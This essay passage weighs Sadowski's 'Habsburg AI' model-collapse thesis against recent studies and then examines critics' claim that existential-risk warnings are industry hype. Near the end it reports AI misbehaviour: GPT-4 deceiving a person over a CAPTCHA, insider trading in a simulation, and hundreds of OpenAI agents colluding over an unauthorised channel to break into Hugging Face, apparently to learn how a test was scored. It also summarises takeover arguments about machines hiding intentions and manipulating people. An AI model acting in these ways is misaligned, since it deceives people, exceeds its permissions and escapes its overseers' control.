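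Schaeffer and colleagues think accumulation is the realistic case, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They expect models to lose rare material, though they cannot say how much or how quickly, but they do not expect a catastrophic loss of performance. Two of them also worked on the 2024 accumulation paper, so their assessment of it is not independent, but their involvement makes their concession about rare material more telling.

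Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, set up a harsher test. Over six stages the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%, and at every stage the newest model rewrote all the older text, so none of the originals were kept unaltered. The researchers noticed that models are unusually confident about text they generated themselves, so they changed the training rule to ignore any word the model already predicts with a probability above a set threshold, such as 90%. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, notes that the method delays the problem without removing it.

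According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can even learn entirely from another model without collapsing if the teacher's own data comes from stable sources. The Habsburg comparison therefore fits a closed group of models that train on one another's output, not every model that learns from another.

### Are current models getting worse?

The web already contains plenty of synthetic text. A 2025 Ahrefs study of 900,000 English-language pages, cited in ITPro's *What is model collapse*, found that about 2.5% were purely AI-generated and 71.7% mixed human and machine writing. If this text were ruining new models, the damage should appear in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Developers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

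Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

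Sadowski has suggested that companies have good reason to play down the problem to investors, and such a company would choose to publish a chart of good news. Still, publishing the figures also helps OpenAI's competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

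A bigger weakness is that OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. Progress on code may not carry over to prose, let alone to the rare material that collapse removes first. And if models wrote some of that code, the loss may have fallen partly because models got better at predicting text like their own, which inbreeding would also cause.

The sudden speed-up is also open to dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes it to OpenAI fixing its pretraining after two stalled years and applying the research it had saved up. This would make the acceleration less remarkable, but if the company's models were decaying, their loss would not fall at all.

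Loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Tests of finished models are more useful for this, and they don't appear to show a general decline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three measures around the time that models that reason step by step arrived. On a fourth, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, progress was steady.

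Stable accuracy could still hide a loss of variety. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small model answer the same 3,000 questions in each of five rounds, retraining it each time on its own answers. Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words, fell by 60% in four rounds. Accuracy also dropped from 86.7% to 80% among the fifth of test questions on which the model was most confident.

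Most of the narrowing came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a common setting that excludes unlikely words when the model writes. In one run without either, entropy stayed flat. So a developer can avoid this damage, but one who watches only the accuracy score may not notice it. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about loss, an average that can hold steady while the range of a model's predictions shrinks.

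### What Sadowski can say in reply

Sadowski's best defence is that his claim is conditional. Crawford writes in *Eating the Future* that "AI will eat itself, then gradually collapse into nonsense and noise", but Sadowski's definition covers only a system "heavily trained" on other models' output, which a company can avoid building if it keeps its human data.

This defence makes the term less useful for describing current models, because they don't meet its definition. Sadowski also didn't always stress the condition. In August 2024, four months after Gerstgrasser and colleagues released their results, he told AFP that his term had "only become more relevant", as The Guardian Nigeria reported. According to Making Science Public, metaphors of this kind present the problem as "inevitable decay rather than a solvable engineering problem". The objection succeeds on this point, because the experiments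 describe a problem that engineers can largely manage, which makes a dynasty that died out through inbreeding a poor comparison.

Sadowski's claim about lost diversity, which he emphasised in his more careful definition, is better supported. The faces without glasses and the narrowing answers are both evidence for it. The loss is also unlikely to affect everyone equally, since Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events in the data often concern marginalised groups.

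The research also raises a question about ownership that the metaphor misses. If a store of human writing protects models against collapse, it matters who has one. Shumailov and colleagues expect a "first mover advantage" for whoever collected data before model output spread across the web, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold such collections. A newcomer would have to buy one or sift the web for human text. This gives firms a reason to hoard data, and that incentive fits Sadowski's political economy better than a prediction that their models will degrade.

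Rising capability is harder to reconcile with the argument of his 2025 book that every machine needs human labour. That may remain true but matter less as AI improves. A company that needs ten people where it used to need a hundred still depends on labour, but ninety people are out of work. Jon Bateman, the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast, made a related point to a guest. If AI is only an excuse for layoffs that companies wanted anyway, and the technology then fails, the trend will probably end fairly quickly. If the technology works, those jobs may not come back, and exposing the hidden workers behind AI will do little for the people who lost them.

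## Is talk of existential risk hype? The dispute with safety researchers

The more AI can do, the harder it is to dismiss the warning that people might lose control of it. Many critics of the industry dismiss this warning as another form of hype. Sadowski shares much of their outlook, but he seems to have said very little about extinction or loss of control himself, and his allies make most of the argument that the warning is hype.

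### What Sadowski has said

He came closest in his interview with Hendrix, where he mocked the industry for claiming to be on the path to "the techno cyber God of artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do whatever people can, and do it better. Sadowski was talking about the industry's credibility. Technology companies had spent years promoting cryptocurrencies and other blockchain products that the public found silly. Then, right after the fraudulent exchange FTX collapsed, they announced that AI would upend everybody's life. People who already thought the companies ridiculous now heard them talk about world domination, and in his view the companies had "kneecapped themselves".

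This joke about a boast leaves open whether a very capable system would be dangerous. Sadowski's allies think frightening talk helps to sell AI, whereas he thinks grandiose talk has reduced public trust in the industry. Both could be right if the talk impresses investors and puts off everyone else.

According to Forelle, the last chapter of Sadowski's 2025 book argues that the companies selling the future leave room only for utopias that depend on them. That argument could be extended to a catastrophe that only the leading AI companies know how to prevent. But Forelle describes the chapter as being about utopias, so it would be unfair to attribute the extension to Sadowski.

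His podcast, *This Machine Kills*, is harder to use as evidence because the episode notes are unsigned and may reflect either his views or those of his co-host, Edward Ongweso Jr. In a September 2025 episode, they divided the industry's boosters into those who worship AGI, those who want everyday applications and those who see a power struggle with China. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, held all three positions at once. In another episode, the hosts mocked an essay on ChatGPT that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, including its "vague warnings of risk and responsibility".

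A March 2026 episode discussed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI. The hosts thought the two sides disagreed about what the technology can currently do, not about whether anyone should build AI weapons. They warned listeners not to mistake Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a hero of the resistance. The hosts are scornful of the people who warn about existential risk, which is different from claiming that the warnings are false.

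### His allies' case

Ongweso has made that claim outright. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ongweso (2023) answered a week later in The Nation with *AI Doesn't Pose an Existential Risk—but Silicon Valley Does*, which compares the threat to Saddam Hussein's imaginary weapons of mass destruction.

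Following the technology columnist Brian Merchant, Ongweso calls the warnings a marketing strategy that makes the product sound powerful and lets companies shape regulation to protect firms already in the market. He argues that the warnings also drown out reporting on harms that have already happened, such as surveillance, the theft of artists' work and the use of underpaid workers in the Global South. His best evidence is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to leave the European Union if it went ahead with regulation, while proposing that only firms with enough resources to invest in safety should develop AI. Schmidt was blunter that spring, telling NBC that nobody in government could get the rules right and that he would rather the current companies set the boundaries.

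Emily Bender and Alex Hanna put the point differently. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. She also objects to "citations to the future". Nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will get 50, she argues, but people routinely excuse AI that way. This is very close to Sadowski's account of companies that sell a future as though it had already arrived.

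The comparison fits some people inside the companies, and Hanna points out that many who work on AI alignment (making a system's goals match what people want) are employed there. It doesn't fit people who want to stop the technology well, because someone campaigning for a pause can't think the outcome is inevitable. Not all safety researchers think the outcome is imminent, either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence" (*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete).

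Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has called existential risk a "ghost story", but she also has a moral objection that applies even if the risk is real. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her concern that arguments about existential risk imply we should wait until the most privileged people are in danger before treating a risk as big enough to matter. A safety researcher could accept this objection, agree that low-wage workers are in trouble now, and still think extinction worth preventing, since it would kill those workers too.

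### Who gains, and whether it is true

AI companies have a commercial reason to talk up existential risk, but that doesn't show how large the risk is. It is a reason to consult other people, and many who take the risk seriously have no AI to sell. Lovely's essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. Their answers are informed guesses, and researchers can be wrong about where their own field is going, but they gave them before most of the industry's advertising.

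The worry itself is much older. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines would at some stage take control, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the year before Altman and others founded OpenAI. A few months before founding it, Altman said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", then added that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark supports both sides, because he evidently held the belief, or at least voiced it, before he had a product to promote, but he had also already noticed that it was no obstacle to business. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related complaint, that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may be the best version of the charge, since it doesn't assume anyone is lying.

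In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) sets out the argument the critics would have to answer. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so it would be strange if nobody could ever build anything better, and recent progress suggests it might not take long. Such a machine could have almost any goal, because intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Whatever its goal, the machine would have reason to keep itself running, acquire resources, and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. It wouldn't need robots, because it could persuade or trick people into acting for it.

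Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are openly with safety research, admits that the claim about dangerous goals is "not literally proven". It is also fair to doubt whether a system that comes out of actual training would pursue one goal so single-mindedly. But he complains that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain which step fails, and the complaint is just. Ongweso's essay, for instance, describes the industry's politics at length and never discusses whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. (Häggström goes on to speculate about his opponents' psychology, which is no better an argument than asking who profits.)

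Political economy can explain why executives talk as they do and why newspapers cover what they say, but it has no method for telling whether a machine will obey. It can help explain why a company might build the machine before anyone knows whether it will, and on this question safety researchers and Marxists are closer than either group usually admits. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, discussed capitalism and the "dangerous race" between companies in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs Are Playing Dice with Humanity's Future*, an interview with Lovely for Most Interesting People. He also considers the choice between ethics and safety a false one.

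Häggström recommends the Production Web, a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, to readers who find paperclips too cartoonish. In it, companies automate their management as well as their labour, and trade with one another faster and faster until people can no longer stop them. This is more or less the "perpetual value machine" that Sadowski attributes to investors, but in the scenario the machine works and everyone, including the investors, loses control of it. Sadowski believes that such a machine is impossible. If he is wrong, his own account of the industry is alarming, because he told Hendrix that technology companies will act "in the way that capitalists have always acted", and capitalists have not usually waited for proof of safety when a rival was about to overtake them.

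### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Whether worry about extinction draws attention away from older problems such as biased software is an empirical question. It does if the public and politicians have a fixed amount of attention for AI. But as Häggström points out, the amount may not be fixed. Alarm about extinction could get more people interested in all of AI's effects, and some of that interest would go to the older problems.

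He reports two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after that spring's open letters about existential risk, and found that they rose substantially over the rest of the year. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may not have contributed to the rise. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first encountered safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

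The larger test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

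This is strong evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing, but weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is limited. Bender and Hanna begin their book *The AI Con* with Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asking the guests at a 2023 forum for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. They think he should have asked about deepfake pornography and automated weapons targeting. A survey experiment can't show what the senators would otherwise have discussed, but the forum was the eighth of nine, and others in the series covered work, elections and privacy.

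Häggström expected to find ethicists and safety researchers accusing each other equally, but found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. White House officials have also dismissed the safety researchers' concerns. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful", according to Obsolete, and David Sacks, the administration's AI czar at the time, declared the doomers' predictions wrong. The ethicists, however, want attention to move to regulating present harms, while people in Sacks's camp fear that regulation of any kind will smother the industry.

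### Do warnings serve the industry?

Several of the biggest sellers of AI don't use talk of extinction to promote it, which suggests that such talk isn't mainly a sales technique. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". When Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Both companies have raised money for AI without difficulty.

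OpenAI fits the critics' description better. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The following year his company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund the $100 million political action committee that Sadowski and Ongweso discussed in their episode on AGI. This record is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that extinction should be a global priority, or with the theory that OpenAI raised the alarm to get strict rules passed. The simplest reading is that OpenAI, like companies in other industries, likes regulation in general but dislikes most of the specific laws proposed.

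Anthropic has a better record on legislation. It endorsed SB 53, the later California law that Obsolete calls the first major American AI safety bill. In November 2026 Amodei also announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, a delay that costs it money. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

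A critic can fairly call that good publicity for little sacrifice. But the estimate is small largely because one company's pause does little while its competitors carry on, so it is better evidence about the race than about Amodei's sincerity. Either way, voluntary restraint by one firm is a poor substitute for rules that bind all of them, and Ongweso and the safety researchers should be able to agree on that.

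### Is loss of control only speculation?

In 2024, Häggström could offer only what he called isolated and relatively harmless examples of AI deception. In one, GPT-4 deceived a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. In another, it traded on inside information in a simulated company. He worried that more capable models might deceive people more systematically.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had taken part, after communicating through an unauthorised channel. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows a large group of systems acting together against the intentions of the people who ran them, which many critics had treated as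 science fiction. It is still a long way from a plan to take over the world.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. That reason for expecting low risk will weaken as the models improve.

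On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The suit treats a loss of control as corporate negligence, which fits Sadowski's way of thinking surprisingly well. Bender objected to KQED that sentences in which AI does things of its own accord leave people out and hide who is accountable. Here the accountable party is easy to identify, because OpenAI chose to run the agents and decided how to contain them. But the state's case only makes sense if the agents did something that OpenAI had failed to prevent, so even if the company is to blame, researchers still need to find out why such failures happen.

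### Where the camps meet

Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, has tried to hold both positions. In spring 2026 he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", whose guests included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the event as the latest step in his "descent into doomerism".

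In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems that show certain warning signs, and would pause development of advanced AI. The bill is hard to describe as an advertisement for the industry or a favour to incumbents, since it would forbid the leading companies to build what they have promised their investors. Bender and Hanna's objection to the panel might still apply, because a law against superintelligence would do nothing directly for a worker whom existing software has already displaced. The pause would do more, because it would halt the next round of systems whatever their makers call them.

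Sadowski's own principles partly support such a law. The Luddites, he told Hendrix, concluded that a machine doesn't deserve to exist if it causes irreparable harm and nobody can feasibly modify it. But they had worked with their machines for years and knew what the owners were doing with them. Safety researchers want to apply the test to a machine that doesn't exist yet. They argue that once it is built, there may be nobody able to destroy it.
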